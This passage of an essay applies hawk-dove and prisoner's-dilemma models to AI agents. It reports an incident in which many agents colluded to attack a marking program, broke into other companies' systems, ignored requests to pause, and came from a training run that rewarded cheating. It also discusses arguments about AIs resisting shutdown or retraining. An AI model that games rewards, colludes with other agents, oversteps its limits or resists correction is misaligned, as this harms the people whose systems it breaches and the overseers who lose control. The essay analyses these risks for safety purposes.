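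Drexler's argument requires systems with different roles and limited contact, but these agents were working on similar problems and could exchange messages freely. OpenAI's monitors, which are also AI systems, would have flagged the attack because they had a separate job. The incident is therefore evidence against the idea that agents will police each other simply because there are many of them, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people can build a working check. We can learn little from it about Bostrom's case, since these agents were far from being able to defeat everyone else.

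### Agents that act together

The hawk-dove models treat each animal as a separate competitor. If hundreds of agents act together, the risk to each becomes tiny. For example, if 700 agents attack a victim that always injures one of them, and C = 4, the average loss per attacker is less than 0.01.

Each attacker's share of the prize may not shrink as the group grows, either. Eight chimpanzees that win a fruit tree have to share the fruit, but 700 agents that obtain a file can each have a full copy. If each agent would gain 2 by attacking and 1 by sharing peacefully, an injury to one attacker would deter the group only if it were worse than a loss of 700. This assumes that an injury harms only the agent that suffers it.

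When agents act jointly, retaliating against individual agents is almost useless, but acting against their common owner is more effective because one action at the shared source can stop hundreds of them. For example, no new copies of the main model could run once OpenAI locked away its weights. An animal facing several attackers, by contrast, would have to fight each one or frighten it off.

It is less clear why the agents cooperated. Sharing a model is evidently not enough, since copies of the same AI model frequently attacked each other in Chupilkin's games. They did so even though copies might seem like the extreme case of close relatives, among whom fighting disappeared in one of the evolutionary models described earlier.

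A shared problem may explain more. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. METR used AI systems to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It counted 97 that were interested in the marking program and 89 that were looking for solutions or other agents' records, but only 21 that mentioned helping others or strengthening the group. (An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.)

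Yet self-interest doesn't fully explain the cooperation. METR noticed no free-riding, though one would expect independent rivals in this position to take what others found and contribute little, much as Doves benefit from Retaliators. Explicit trades were rare, most agents shared their findings without asking for anything, and some gave up their own chance of success. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

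The cooperation extended beyond copies of one model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that a second OpenAI model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The group also did not act as a single agent, since some members overwrote each other's work and some ignored requests to pause.

All of these agents came from one developer, so we can't tell from the incident whether agents from rival companies would have cooperated. Rivals' agents may still have much in common, since nearly all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* were built on three families of models. To count the independent opponents in a market of a thousand agents, we would need to know how similarly the agents behave as well as who owns them.

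### What makes a kind of agent spread

Retaliation can leave an animal worse off after a fight and still succeed as a strategy, because natural selection acts on the average result of an inherited rule. The spread of AI agents depends instead on developers, who train new versions and decide which to release, and on users, who decide which to keep.

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argued that this process is still natural selection because AI systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. He expected competition between companies and between armed forces to favour systems that gain influence and avoid being replaced, even at people's expense. He thought reciprocity would not protect people for long. An animal returns favours because its partner has something to offer, but a far more capable AI might gain little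 from human help and more from dealing with other AIs.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development looks more like domestication. Breeders who choose the calmest dogs get calm dogs, even though the dogs compete to be chosen. Developers and customers can likewise choose obedient, unaggressive systems. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

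The July incident suggests that domestication can go wrong well before that. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded elaborate forms of cheating, which became more frequent during the run. The developers had selected for high scores, not for a model that breaks into other companies' systems, but some of the behaviour that produced high scores was harmful. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, in an attempt to select for restraint.

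A simple calculation shows how strong such selection must be. Suppose that agents which ignore their limits complete 10% more tasks than restrained ones, and that users adopt each kind in proportion to the tasks it completes. If 1% of agents ignore their limits at first, about half will do so after 48 rounds of adoption. If developers and users also withdraw more than about 9% of the offending agents in each round, the offenders' share falls instead. Withdrawal has the same role here as injury in the animal models, and it need not be very frequent, but it has to target the offenders. If people withdraw 9% of all agents because they can't tell which ones ignored their limits, the offenders' share grows as fast as it would without any withdrawals.

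### Making peaceful exchange pay

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) proposes giving AI systems a reason to keep the peace. It describes people and highly capable AIs with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. People might switch off or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, and the AI might try to disempower people first. Each side has a reason to attack, regardless of what it expects the other to do.

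Their remedy is to let such AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then gain from trade, and each would lose those gains by attacking. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, so the law would have to change a good deal.

Under the earlier condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, trade makes peace easier to sustain, but it helps much less once an attacker could take nearly everything. With payoffs of 5 for attacking a peaceful partner (T), 3 for mutual peace (R) and 1 for mutual conflict (P), w must be at least 0.5. If trade raises R to 4, the minimum falls to 0.25. But if one side becomes so powerful that T rises to 20, the minimum is 0.89 without the extra trade and 0.84 with it.

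Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at every task, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Hendrycks's argument suggests that these gains may not be enough, since they could be small compared with what a much stronger AI could seize.

Property would also give an AI something to forfeit, like the deposit in Gatta and colleagues' model, and a court could take it without a fight. The threat of forfeiture would deter only an AI that lasts long enough to use its property and acts to keep it, which excludes an agent that ends with its task. An agent that can copy itself might move its property to another name before a court acts. Wealth could also make an AI harder to resist, so property rights could give it a reason for restraint while weakening the parity on which that restraint depends.
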